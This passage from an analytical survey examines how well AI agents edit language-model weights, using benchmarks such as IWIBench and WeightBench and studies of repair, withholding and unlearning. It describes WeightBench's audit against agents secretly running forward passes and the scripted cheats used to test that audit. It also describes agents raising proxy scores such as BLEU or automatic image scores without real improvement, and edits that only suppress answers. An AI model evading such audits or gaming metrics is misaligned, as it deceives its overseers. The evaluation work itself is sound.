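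## How reliably can agents make a requested edit, such as withholding one fact?

In the Qwen repair, Astra could change anything that raised the mathematics score. A request to withhold one fact gives an agent less freedom, because it must change one answer and keep all the others the same. *IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, 4 November 2026) tested how well agents carry out such requests. *WeightBench*, also from November 2026, tests agents on repairs under stricter limits and on recognising edits that can't work.

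### Ten kinds of request

The target model in IWIBench is Gemma 3 4B IT, a Google model with about four billion weights. The editor agent receives a written objective, some practice examples, the relevant tokens and a list of the model's weight matrices. It has four tools:

- `read_weights` returns parts of a matrix or statistics about it.
- `write_weights` replaces, fills, scales or copies values, or adds a low-rank matrix, the kind of change ROME makes.
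- `run_target` has Gemma answer a prompt.
- `inspect_target` runs Gemma on a fixed text and returns numbers from inside the forward pass.

The editor has no access to gradients and, unlike Astra in the Qwen repair, cannot run Python. For each edit, it gets up to 64 turns and 128 tool calls. It can have Gemma write up to 64 answers and can inspect up to 16 texts.

Von Csefalvay and colleagues tested ten editor configurations on ten families of request. Each family has three episodes, where an episode is one attempt at one request, and each configuration ran once on all thirty. When an editor submits its changes, the test software loads the original and the edited Gemma in separate fresh processes, so that only the changed weights carry over. It then gives both models the same questions, none of which the editor has seen.

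Some of these are target questions, where the answer should change. The others are controls. Every episode has 64 general controls on arithmetic, facts and exact copying, plus questions close to the edit and instructions that should override it. For example, a model edited to answer in French by default should still answer in English on request. The reward for an episode is

$$\text{reward} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{e-b}{1-b}\right)\times r$$

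- $b$ is the share of target questions that the original model already answers as requested.
- $e$ is the share that the edited model answers as requested.
- $r$ is the share of controls still correct after the edit, out of those the original model got right.

Suppose the request is to stop Gemma from naming Italy's capital, and the test has three target questions and 80 control questions that the original model answers correctly. The original model names Rome every time, so its refusal rate is $b = 0$. After the edit, it refuses two of the three target questions and answers 76 of the 80 controls correctly, a control accuracy of 0.95. The reward is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.95 = 0.63$. If the original model had already refused one target question, the gain would be $(\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3})/(1-\tfrac{1}{3}) = 0.5$ and the reward would be 0.475. An edit that lowers the refusal rate gets a reward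 of zero, the same as no edit.

This table gives the best average reward that any editor achieved in each family:

| Family | Example | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Selective factual withholding | Answer "I withhold that association" when asked for Italy's capital | 1.00 |
| Alias acquisition | Treat "saffron" as a word for a cube | 0.99 |
| Lexical inhibition | Avoid the word "dog" but still give the facts | 0.99 |
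| Recoding | Label a negative review "marble" | 0.96 |
| Local factual update | Replace Justin Trudeau with Mark Carney as Canada's prime minister | 0.67 |
| Default response language | Answer in French unless asked otherwise | 0.64 |
| Resistance to false suggestions | Reject the claim that 26 + 52 is 75 | 0.50 |
| Terminology preference | Write "centre" for "center" | 0.33 |
| Answer-length control | Give a complete answer in 20 to 35 words | 0.11 |
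| Structured response default | Return extracted details in JSON, a data format | 0.00 |

### Which editors succeeded

The overall reward is the average over the ten families, of which withholding and factual update are the closest to unlearning. Low, medium and high refer to how much reasoning the setting allows.

| Editor | Overall reward | Withholding: successes out of 9 | Factual update: reward |
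|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 0.460 | 6 | 0.667 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 0.455 | 9 | 0.667 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 0.436 | 3 | 0.667 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 0.425 | 2 | 0.544 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.293 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 0.241 | 0 | 0.322 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 0.215 | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.055 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.046 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 |

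Even the best editor earned less than half of the possible reward. The order of the top four is weak evidence that one is better than another. Sol did better at medium than at low reasoning on six episodes, worse on six and equally well on eighteen. The gap between these four and the three open-weight models at the bottom is much more convincing, since each of the four improved Gemma's target answers in 17 or 18 of the thirty episodes and the open-weight models did so in only one or two. GLM 5.3 made 84 tool calls over all thirty episodes, fewer than three per episode. DeepSeek made 1,891 and still improved the target answers in only two episodes.

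Von Csefalvay and colleagues think developers taught the skill to specific models, because the older models and the open models have so little of it. That's possible, but a general improvement in capability would produce much the same pattern.

The successful editors did little visible damage. The original Gemma answered 2,288 control questions correctly over the thirty episodes. The edited models still answered 2,222 of them correctly after Sol's edits at medium reasoning and 2,268 after Astra's. In the withholding family, Sol's reward at high reasoning is exactly 1, which requires succeeding on all nine target questions without losing any controls.

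Those nine questions concern only three facts, and Sol made one edit for each. An editor that succeeds with half of all facts would get three out of three one time in eight, so the perfect score is encouraging but doesn't show that Sol is reliable. It also isn't clear that more reasoning helped. At low reasoning, Sol got only two answers right in total, so if there were three questions for each fact, it didn't fully succeed with any of them. If the reasoning setting made no difference, three full successes among six edits would all occur at the high setting one time in twenty. That would be modest evidence if the comparison had been chosen in advance, but withholding stands out here because it improved the most of ten families. Sol's average reward over the other nine fell from 0.448 at low reasoning to 0.395 at high, while reasoning tokens rose almost thirteenfold.

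### What lies beneath the refusal

von Csefalvay and colleagues also call the withholding family "selective unlearning" and describe the task as eliminating an item of knowledge. What the test rewards is a sentence. To answer "I withhold that association" for Italy's capital and still name the capital of France, the edited model has to recognise the question about Italy. A model that had never learned the fact would guess, or answer that it did not know. Among the controls are unrelated uses of the answer, so "Rome" has to stay available elsewhere. A perfect score therefore shows that an agent can suppress an answer precisely.

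Like the experiment by Li and colleagues, the benchmark measures only the model's answers. It does not search the activations for the fact or include a relearning test.

The location of Astra's edits gives more direct evidence. All 273 of its successful write requests went to a single matrix, which has one row for each token and which Gemma uses at both its input and its output. At the input, the row serves as the token's vector. At the output, Gemma multiplies each row by the final vector to get a score for that token, and the scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Astra's final edits changed only this matrix, so they left the weights in Gemma's attention blocks and MLPs unchanged, including whatever those weights store about the facts. The paper describes similar operations by the other editors but gives no such count for Sol.

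An edit to an output row works much like a simplified ROME. Let $w$ be the row for a token and $h$ the final vector on some prompt, so that the token's score is $w^{T}h$. In its factual updates, Astra took the vector $h_*$ from the relevant prompt and added a small multiple of it to the row for the first token of the new answer:

$$w' = w+\eta h_*, \qquad w'^{T}h = w^{T}h + \eta\,h_*^{T}h$$

With $h_* = (3,4)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the score on the chosen prompt rises by $0.1\times 25 = 2.5$. A prompt with the final vector $(4,3)$ gets nearly the same increase, 2.4, and one with $(4,-3)$ gets none. As with ROME's keys, this overlap between vectors carries the edit over to rephrased questions but also causes unintended changes on other prompts.

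Agents have to choose the size of $\eta$ carefully. When Sol at low reasoning edited Gemma's answer about the Canadian prime minister, it first overshot and made Gemma repeat "Mark", then reduced the change and got two out of three right. GPT-6.1 Terra also overshot and never recovered. Astra needed several corrections to change Gemma's answer about the chief executive of Intel, which was originally "Pat Gelsinger". Its first edit made Gemma repeat itself. A weaker edit produced "Lipman", and a change to the following token produced "Lip-Lip Ling". With the final version, Gemma answered "Lip-Bu Tan" to the practice question and two rephrasings.

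When Astra submitted this edit, it warned that the edited model might now answer questions about Intel's past chief executives incorrectly. Astra's reward for factual updates equals the reward for six successes out of nine with no controls lost. So it seems either the Intel edit received no reward in the final test, or the controls did not detect the damage Astra had found.

Blocking a word can also let close substitutes through. Astra had to stop Gemma from using "doctor" and "teacher". When asked for a common term for a physician, Gemma answered "Doc" after one edit, "Phys" after another, and finally "physician". For an educator, its answer changed from "Teach" to "Instructor". The final edit passed both target questions and kept all 66 controls, so it counted as a complete success under the rules. The intermediate answers are consistent with a model that still knows the word and has only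 had its usual spelling blocked. An address such as Ines Falk's could leak similarly, through an abbreviation or a different format.

The structured-response family shows how narrow an edit can be. Astra taught Gemma to return a name in JSON when the prompt began "Identify this person's name". On unseen prompts, which began "Extract the person's name from this note", Gemma extracted all 64 names correctly but put none of them in JSON. If a refusal were tied this closely to one wording, most rewordings of the question would get around it.

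Comparing a model's weights with a known original would show more than its answers do. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small example. A column of weights starts as $(1,2)$, and damage adds $(3,0)$, making it $(4,2)$. An editor that removes the whole horizontal component leaves $(0,2)$. The model may then behave normally again, although its weights differ from the original. In their experiments on damaged models, Bolla and colleagues therefore measured the distance to the original weights separately from the score. Most unlearning requests have no reference model for such a comparison.

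### WeightBench and the cost of damage

WeightBench has 42 tasks in five tracks. Agents read what a network does from its weights (10 tasks), repair faulty networks (13), recognise infeasible edits (5), write networks from nothing (6) and compress models without data (8). The networks range from about 2,000 weights to 7 billion. Each task has a score between 0 and 1:

$$S = G\times e^{-2.23D}\times(1-0.1u)\times\left(1-0.1\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right)$$

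- $G$ is the gain. For a repair, it is the improvement as a share of the room for improvement.
- $D$ is the collateral damage, the drop on general tests such as MMLU.
- $u$ measures the size of the edit. An edit that exceeds the task's size limit scores zero.
- $E/E_{\max}$ is the share of the allowed forward passes and other probes that the agent used.

A repair that closes 60% of the gap, lowers the general score by 5 percentage points, has $u = 0.5$ and uses every probe scores $0.6\times0.894\times0.95\times0.9 = 0.46$. The damage penalty matters most. A 10-point drop on the general tests takes a fifth off the score, whereas losing a tenth of the controls in IWIBench takes off a tenth. The other two penalties can take off at most 19% together, so they mainly distinguish between agents that found a working repair.

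### Measures against hidden training

WeightBench is meant to test what agents can work out from the weights without trial and error, so each task allows few or no forward passes. The designers put agents in a closed environment, without internet access or the usual software for running models, to keep them from secretly running extra passes.

To detect forward passes, the software traces how the agent's Python code uses the weights. It looks for the typical sequence in which code multiplies activations by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by another weight matrix. A simple cap on computation would also block some legitimate ways of analysing a matrix, because they take more arithmetic than a forward pass. Every probe and warning goes into a ledger whose entries are cryptographically chained, so later tampering would be visible. The scores come from this ledger,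 regardless of what the agent reports about its work. The designers also rearrange the target networks, without changing what they compute, so that memorised positions are useless.

The team tested these safeguards with 29 scripted ways of cheating and 30 honest scripts, each run three times. The audit flagged 28 of the 29 cheats every time, the closed environment blocked the remaining one, and no honest script set off a warning. That is a good result for known tricks, but fixed scripts can't show how well the safeguards would work against an agent that invents a new one.

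The audit flagged 39 of the benchmark's 312 runs. A flagged run scores zero until a person reviews it, and nobody had reviewed any of them when the paper appeared, so the published scores are lower bounds. A flag doesn't necessarily mean that the agent tried to cheat, because the audit's 28 kinds of warning include missing or malformed records.

The unreviewed runs make close rankings unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.568 overall on the 38 tasks it took part in, compared with 0.546 for Claude Opus 5.5. Sol had seven flagged runs and Opus had eleven. Changing a single repair task from zero to full marks would change Sol's overall score by 0.022, the entire gap between the two models.

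### Repairs fall short of gradient-based fixes

The repair track includes language models that loop or flatter their users, and control networks that fail at a physical task. These are the scores:

| Agent | All 13 repair tasks | 9 tasks without looping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | not run | 0.571 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.404 | about 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.381 | about 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.300 | about 0.43 |

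WeightBench doesn't list the Claude scores in the last column, but they can be calculated from its overall averages with and without the four looping tasks. Sol did not attempt these tasks, each of which takes more than an hour of GPU time, so comparing Sol's 0.571 with Opus's 0.404 would exaggerate the difference. Opus leads Sonnet only because of the looping tasks, where Opus scored above zero on three of the four and Sonnet on one.

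Astra repaired Qwen's looping fault with fifty rounds of feedback. Under WeightBench's limits, Opus averaged only about 0.3 on the four looping tasks, and no other agent that attempted them came close. The feedback probably accounted for much of Astra's success, although the two experiments also used different agents and scoring.

WeightBench reports that no agent repaired a language model nearly as well as a gradient-fitted fix did, but it doesn't give the size of the gap. The comparison is also unequal. The reference solutions for 21 of the 42 tasks use only what the agent can use, while the others need more, such as gradient training on sample prompts. The latter solutions show that a good edit exists, but an agent that sees only the weights may have no way to find it.

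*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) describes experiments that trained a tiny fraction of a small model's weights to stop it from looping. Training 140 weights chosen using gradients was enough for most of the improvement. When the weights were chosen at random, 1,398 were too few, and training matched that result only at 139,750. The repair can thus be very small, and most of the difficulty is in finding the right weights, which gradients directly indicate.

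### Telling a blocked ability from a missing one

In WeightBench's infeasibility track, agents have to refuse edits that can't succeed. They must distinguish tasks where the model has an ability but can't use it, such as mathematics hidden by looping, from tasks that would require knowledge the model never had. WeightBench treats the second kind as infeasible within its tight limits on edit size.

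The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every task in this track, which is about chance. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.260 and DeepSeek v4-flash 0.181. Flagged and unfinished runs count as zero, so these lower scores don't necessarily mean that those two models judged worse than chance.

Five tasks is a small sample, but the result was consistent, with all three models at chance on every task. This matters for unlearning because an edit may only block an ability instead of removing it, and an agent that can't distinguish a blocked ability from a missing one by examining the weights can't use them to confirm removal. The MIT experiments suggest that more access would help. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* reports that the agent couldn't tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but could once it was able to inspect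 their attention patterns.

Whether an edit is feasible also depends on the limits set for it. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 added exact multiplication of numbers up to 20 digits to two small language models that couldn't do it even with step-by-step reasoning. The agent wrote new attention heads and MLP units into the existing layers, with a switch that keeps them off unless the prompt fits a template. All ten sessions produced a module that solved every test problem at the lengths the models had been unable to handle. However, the modules take up space for 63 to 197 million new values, far more than a small patch, and the agent worked from a manual that already explained the algorithm.

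For two other tasks, following walking directions and evaluating logical expressions, the manual gave no design, but 17 of 20 sessions still produced a working module within the 12-hour limit. This is much better evidence of reliability than a single run, and Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the test sets and the rules for success in advance. But both tasks have an exact procedure that the agent can work out and check. An agent could use the same technique to make a model refuse one question, but this would add a switch beside the original weights and leave the fact in them.

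### How much a repeated attempt can differ

IWIBench has one run per episode, and WeightBench has one or two per task, so their results depend partly on luck. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can vary between runs. Astra ran three independent searches to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics, under much the same conditions as the MIT team used. The score on unseen problems rose by 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 percentage points, so the second search alone would have made the method look nearly useless.

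All three edits changed the same matrix, in layer 23, whereas the MIT edit was in layers 15 and 19. The most successful of the three changed 1,023 values, and the least successful changed more than a million. Apparently the same fault can be fixed by several edits in different places, so finding one that works doesn't show that the agent has found where the behaviour comes from.

Progress on practice problems poorly predicted the final result. In a search on the larger Qwen3.5-9B, one edit raised the practice score in mathematics by 29.7 points but lowered the score on unseen problems by 0.35 points. Astra discarded that edit. It kept the original weights in six of the 16 searches, which did no harm but left those requests unmet, as with the edits that Fan's model withdrew.

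Agents are more consistent when asked to make an existing ability the default. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), four agents edited a model that named capitals correctly 97.0% of the time when the prompt contained 16 examples, but only 1.9% of the time without them. Each agent edited the weights so that the model no longer needed the examples. Averaged over three runs per agent, the edited models got between 87.7% and 93.6% right, about as good as ordinary training of all the weights. Accuracy varied by only a few points between runs.

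The results of these studies can't be combined into one success rate because the studies allow different edits and different budgets, a problem Bolla and colleagues point out in work on weight editing generally. The repeated experiments also didn't test deletion or withholding, so the best available figure for a request like the one about Ines Falk is still Sol's three facts out of three.

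## How much of the result is due to the agent?

An agent can finish a session with a working edit even when the edit didn't need an agent. A cruder change to the weights might have done as much, or an ordinary program might have found the same one. Four comparisons help to tell these cases apart:

- **A random edit of the same size in the same place.** If it works too, the target model only needed a disturbance.
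- **An instruction in the prompt.** If it has the same effect, nobody needed to touch the weights.
- **A standard procedure without a language model.** If it does as well, the agent saved someone work but did not improve the result.
- **A measure hidden from the agent.** It shows what the edit changed apart from the score the agent was trying to raise.

The MIT repair of Qwen kept practice and test problems apart, but it had no random edits for comparison. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) used all four. Its agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a fairly light model, and edited Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a mathematics model with 1.54 billion weights. The agent could read all the weights and a pool of training examples, and test its edits on a development set up to 50 times per run. Unlike Astra, it could also use gradients to fit an edit, though it could not retrain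 the whole model. The team ran each task three times, then tested the final edits on two sets of examples the agent had never seen.

### A better score for the same mathematics

The first task was to raise the model's BLEU score on differential equations. BLEU compares the symbols in an answer with those in a reference answer:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-|a|/|\hat a|}\right)\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

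- $|\hat a|$ and $|a|$ are the numbers of symbols in the model's answer and in the reference.
- $p_n$ is the share of runs of $n$ consecutive symbols in the model's answer that also occur in the reference.

Suppose the reference is `x^{2}+C` and the model writes `x^2+C`. LaTeX typesets both as the same expression. All five symbols of the answer occur in the reference, but only two of its four pairs of adjacent symbols do, and none of its longer runs. The scoring formula therefore gives zero, which the software's smoothing turns into a low score. Adding the two braces raises the score to 1.

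The original model solved 88% of the second-order equations in the development set and 92% of those with a polynomial right-hand side, yet it scored only 0.461 and 0.363. In all three runs, the agent worked out that the score depended on notation and edited the weights to change the model's notation. In one run, it fitted changes to 64 columns of MLP weights by gradient descent. In another, it changed two rows of the token matrix. In the third, it trained a detector for the points where the model might write a brace next, and made the edit act only at those points.

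On the first hidden test set, BLEU rose by 24 to 32% on second-order equations and to between 1.8 and 2.5 times its former value on polynomial ones. The share of second-order equations solved correctly was 76 to 83% after the edits, compared with 81% before. The second hidden set gave much the same result. These are the development scores with the controls:

| Edit | BLEU, second-order | BLEU, polynomial | Second-order solved |
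|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.363 | 88% |
| Agent, three runs | 0.551–0.590 | 0.589–0.886 | 80–84% |
| Random columns in the same layers | 0.463–0.468 | 0.361–0.364 | 82–86% |
| The agent's columns, random direction | 0.457 | 0.359 | 90% |
| Prompt asking for the notation | 0.450 | 0.329 | 82% |
| Same prompt with two example answers | 0.462 | 0.327 | 78% |

The random edits did almost nothing, so the direction of the agent's edit mattered. The prompt failed because the model did not follow it. The prompt asked for `C_{1}`, but the model did not write this in any of its 119 answers to second-order equations in the first hidden set. This model is small, and a better one might well have complied. The team did not try a simpler control, a short script that adds the braces to finished answers. It would probably have brought much of the gain without any edit to the model.

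The agent was asked to improve BLEU, and it did. But BLEU can stay high even when an edit damages the model. When Koltcov and colleagues made one edit 1.5 times as strong, BLEU on second-order equations stayed well above its original level, at 0.542, while the share solved fell from 88% to 40%.

### A classifier written into seven rows

The second task was to sort Reddit comments into six emotions and "neutral". The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines the share of a class's comments that the model finds with the share of the model's guesses for that class that are right. Unlike BLEU, macro-F1 measures the quality of the answers directly.

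The original model scored 0.100 on the first hidden set, and only 39% of its answers were one of the seven labels. During development its most common answer was "sympathetic", which is not on the list. When the team ignored the generated text and took the listed label with the highest probability, the development score rose from 0.133 to 0.20. The model therefore contained some information about emotion that its written answers did not reflect.

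In two of the three runs, the agent trained a linear classifier on the model's final vectors for labelled comments. It then wrote the classifier's coefficients into the seven emotion labels' rows of the embedding matrix, so that the model named whichever emotion the classifier picked. This model, like Gemma in IWIBench, uses the same matrix at both input and output. In the other run, the agent put a classifier into the last layer's MLP.

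| Edit | Macro-F1, first hidden set | Macro-F1, second hidden set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| Agent, three runs | 0.396–0.451 | 0.455–0.476 |
| Ridge classifier in the agent's rows | 0.424 | 0.464 |
| Logistic classifier in the agent's rows | 0.363 | 0.380 |
| Only forcing a listed label | 0.101 | not run |
| Random directions in the same rows | 0.103 | not run |
| Prompt with definitions of the classes | 0.135 | not run |

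The improvement is real this time, but ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients, does as well as the agent and is available in any statistics package. Most of the gain seems to come from ordinary supervised learning on the 2,100 labelled comments in the pool.

The ridge procedure used the rows that the agent had chosen in its first run, so it reproduces the edit but not the search for those rows. I don't think choosing them was very hard, since the model uses them to compute the scores of the seven words. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) likewise calls the final classifier of an image network a natural place for small edits, because retraining that layer alone can correct some faults. The agent also noticed that "disgust" and "sadness" occur in the instructions, so that editing their rows also changes the input, and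 it adjusted for this. The ridge procedure did not, but it scored slightly higher than the agent's first run on the first hidden set.

### When the standard method may search too

Koltcov and colleagues also asked the agent to prune the model by deleting as many MLP units as it could without lowering any score by more than 0.01. On the equations, it deleted 12.5%, 15% and 22% of the units. Standard pruning methods exceeded that limit even at 5%, but they had to delete an equal share from every layer, while the agent could choose where to delete.

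For the emotion task, the team gave an automatic search the same choice and the same maximum of 50 evaluations. It deleted 15.9% of the units. The agent deleted 14%, 21% and 55% in its three runs, and the largest deletion broke the limit on the second hidden set. One automatic search against three agent runs isn't much evidence, but the agent no longer had a consistent lead. The score was also based on the probabilities of the labels, not the words the model wrote, so it didn't capture a side effect. After the two larger deletions, the model named a listed emotion in only 2 to 7% of its answers on the first hidden set.

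*What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (Gao, Xu et al., 2026) compared agents with search methods for editing an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. A typical edit made the generator draw green cats when asked for cats. The agent, either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, wrote a program that proposed directions in which to change the weights, and a numerical optimiser then chose how far to move along each. The baselines were a hand-written program with the same optimiser and a random search over conventional edits, each with 24 trials per edit.

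The main method, which the team had registered in advance, let Opus see its results and rewrite its program. On the prompt that each edit targeted, such as "a cat", it performed on par with the hand-written program and random search. On five related prompts for each edit, it scored 6 percentage points lower than the hand-written program. Astra's first drafts did better in new scenes, where 37.7% of their images showed the right subject and matched the description, compared with 27.7% for the hand-written program and 32.0% for random search. However, the team had not planned this comparison, and the gain over the hand-written program is not statistically significant under the strictest correction for the 288 comparisons the team examined.

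Astra then lost its gain when it rewrote its programs after seeing its results. The share of correct images fell by 9.7 points, although an automatic score of the kind used for feedback rose by 6.2. Such a score measures whether an image is closer to the new description than to the old one. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the subject had vanished from the picture, but the image still counted as a success under the automatic score.

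### A repair procedure without a language model

Yao removes the language model altogether. Forward Weight-Space Programming is a fixed program that uses only forward passes and linear algebra, in four stages:

1. It looks for unusually large weights in each matrix, and records activations on examples that go well and examples that go wrong.
2. It locates the fault, either in the matrix with the most extreme weights or in the layer where the two groups of activations differ most, relative to their spread.
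3. It builds an edit with one of four tools. It can cap extreme weights, project out a direction, rescale activations that have drifted, or solve for new weights by ridge regression.
4. It tests the edit on separate examples, and restores the old weights unless the edit helps without harming other abilities.

A program decides which tool to use by applying fixed thresholds to measurements. Yao compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that had the same tools and measurements, on six kinds of hidden damage to an image model, with three trials of each. The program chose correctly in 15 of 18 trials (83.3%) and the language model in 6 (33.3%).

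This is weaker evidence against agents than it seems. The rule and the agent each got either all three trials of a fault right or none, so the comparison rests on only a few kinds of fault, five for the rule and two for the agent. The same researcher chose the faults, the tools and the thresholds, and five of the six faults suit one of the tools or a pair of them. Whether the examples have labels also greatly narrows the rule's choice of tool, since it uses ridge regression only when they do and projection or rescaling only when they don't.

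The repaired models differed less than the routing scores suggest, with an average accuracy of 63.2% for the program and 53.3% for the language model. Nearly four-fifths of that gap comes from heavy pruning, a single fault on which the program restored accuracy to 51% and the language model left it at 4%. A 27B model is also a poor stand-in for Astra. Yao concedes that frontier models may still help to find hypotheses that the four tools don't cover.

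The procedure also reduces looping, which is a better argument for it. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that Astra had repaired, it raised accuracy from 14.1% to 52.3% on a sample of GSM8K and from 9.6% to 29.6% on a sample of MATH-500, under much tighter token limits than in the MIT experiment. The edit makes the model more likely to end its reasoning when its activations resemble those of a repetitive stretch. So known mathematics can repair much of this fault once someone has diagnosed it. But the paper cites both the MIT experiment and the one in which a Qwen model edited itself, so its author already knew what was wrong. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the procedure changes the same time-step bias that the self-editing model had found, though in the opposite direction.

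Looping also has a simple remedy that doesn't change the weights. In budget forcing, the software ends the model's reasoning shortly before the token limit, so the model has to answer. With about 1,000 tokens per problem, this raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems from 21.9% to 87.5%, while the procedure's edit reached 66.4% under a similar limit. Budget forcing is therefore the first baseline to compare with an agent's repair of looping.

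### Deleting a feature that overlaps with others

Yao proves two limits on edits of this kind, and one of them bears directly on unlearning. Suppose an unwanted feature lies along some directions in a layer's activations, and an editor wants to project them out. Let $U$ be a matrix whose columns are those directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1. Let $h$ be the layer's activation on ordinary text, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The edit replaces $h$ with

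$$h' = h - UU^{T}(h-\mu)$$

so that every ordinary activation takes its average value along the deleted directions. The expected increase in the loss on ordinary text is then at most

$$\frac{K}{2}\,T + K\sqrt{V\,T}, \qquad T=\operatorname{tr}(U^{T}\Sigma U), \quad V=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$$

- $T$ is the variance of ordinary activations along the deleted directions.
- $V$ is their total variance.
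- $K$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change.

If ordinary text never varies along the deleted directions, $T$ is zero and the deletion does no damage. The upper bound on damage rises as a wanted feature overlaps more with those directions.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Let the unwanted feature point along $u=(1,0)$ and a wanted one along $w=(0.6,0.8)$. Suppose ordinary text contains only the wanted feature, in varying amounts with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $V=1$ and $T=0.6^2=0.36$, so the bound is $(0.18+0.6)K=0.78K$. The bound would be zero if the wanted feature pointed along $(0,1)$, perpendicular to $u$, and $1.42K$ if it pointed along $(0.96,0.28)$, almost parallel to $u$.

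A prompt with 2 units of the wanted feature and 3 of the unwanted one has the activation $2w+3u=(4.2,1.6)$. Projecting out $u$ removes the unwanted feature and leaves $(0,1.6)$. A later layer that reads the wanted feature as $w^{T}h$ then gets $0.8\times1.6=1.28$, which is 36% less than the 2 it would get from the wanted feature alone.

An editor that knows $w$ can avoid this loss by subtracting $(h_1-0.75h_2)u$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the coordinates of $h$. In the example, $h_1-0.75h_2$ is 3, and the result is $(1.2,1.6)$, which is the wanted part. But if there is a second wanted feature along $(0.6,-0.8)$, the two wanted directions add up to $(1.2,0)$, which is $1.2u$, so any linear edit that preserves both also preserves the unwanted one. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but they also carry many features that an editor would want to keep. Ines Falk's address probably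 shares directions with other addresses and with other facts about her, so an agent may be unable to delete it with any linear edit at that layer without damaging those other features.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a high value is a warning but doesn't prove that the edit will do harm. Across 84 projections in an image model, Yao found a correlation of about 0.5 between the estimated risk and the actual rise in loss. A low value doesn't show that the deletion worked either, because the unwanted behaviour may have other sources. Projection at one layer completely disabled a backdoor, a planted trigger that makes a model give an attacker's answer. But in Qwen3-8B, it reduced looping after repetitive prompts only from 100% to 91.7%, because several attention heads kept the loop going.

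The other limit concerns additions. If all the layers before an edited one stay frozen, a linear edit can only recombine the features that reach it. Let the rows of $\Phi$ be those features for each example, with a constant added, and let $Y$ hold the desired outputs. Then the smallest squared error that any choice of weights can reach is

$$\min_{W}\|\Phi W^{T}-Y\|^{2}=\|(I-\Pi)Y\|^{2}$$

where $\Pi$ projects onto everything the features can express. What lies outside stays out of reach. Yao tested this with images whose correct label depends on a combination of three separate patches. One network only adds up what it finds in each patch, and edits to its last layer left it at chance, although full training solved the task. A transformer whose attention already combined the patches got every image right after the same kind of edit. An agent can escape this limit by rewriting the earlier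 layers too, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it built multiplication into two language models.

### Place and form, or known mathematics

Koltcov and colleagues credit the agent with finding where to edit and what form the edit should take, and conclude that standard procedures can then do the rest. The claim about where to edit seems weaker to me, because their three edits for the differential equations all work even though each is in a different part of the model. Astra's repeated searches for a looping repair also settled on a different layer from the two used in the MIT edit. If edits work in many places, an automatic search could probably find a suitable place.

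There is better evidence that agents contribute the form of the edit. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, agents wrote tasks into a small model from 16 examples. The researchers turned the agents' usual construction into a script that could vary only the layer and the strength. The script matched the agents on capitals and nearly matched them on opposites. It got only 37.5% of the French translations right, compared with 82 to 85% for the agents' finished edits. On two arithmetic tasks, the script scored close to zero, while the agents scored between 81% and 100%. The agents had changed the construction to suit the task.

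However, gradient descent can also find a suitable form. Four kinds of fine-tuning on the same examples averaged between 86.5% and 88.2% over all six tasks, slightly below the agents' finished edits. The agents had also typed in extra examples from their own knowledge. When they could use only the 16 examples, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 85.8% and Astra 81.0%, so part of their contribution was knowledge of French or arithmetic. This knowledge can be useful in itself. Given the 16 inputs without their answers, Argon supplied the answers, and its finished edits got 94% of the test items right.

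So far, agents have mostly chosen among known techniques and adapted them. All 24 of Astra's first programs for the image generator project the update away from a protected subspace, much as AlphaEdit does, while none of Opus's programs do. What Astra's programs protect varies from one edit to the next. Such choices should matter most when features overlap, because a standard projection then does the most damage. Nobody has yet tested an agent on overlapping features against a search that can choose both where to edit and what form the edit takes. Koltcov and colleagues name a similar comparison as their next step, but for repairs rather than deletion.

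## Can agents design better unlearning algorithms?

Agents can design unlearning algorithms that score better on benchmarks, although some of the methods they have found are older ones with new settings. The agent writes the method, and ordinary gradient training changes the target model. Unlearning suits automated search because a loss such as NPO fits into a line or two of code, training a small model with it takes minutes, and a benchmark then measures how much the model forgot and how much it kept. An agent can therefore try dozens of candidates in a day and build on the best.

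An agent's search can raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Koltcov's agent, for example, raised a model's BLEU score by changing its notation. If an unlearning benchmark checks only answers, an agent gains nothing by removing knowledge rather than suppressing it.

### How EvoMU searches for a loss

Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *EvoMU*, had Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small language model from Alibaba, invent unlearning losses. Qwen writes each loss as a Python function, and the function may use only four quantities. Each is an average log-probability per token,

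$$z = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y|x)$$

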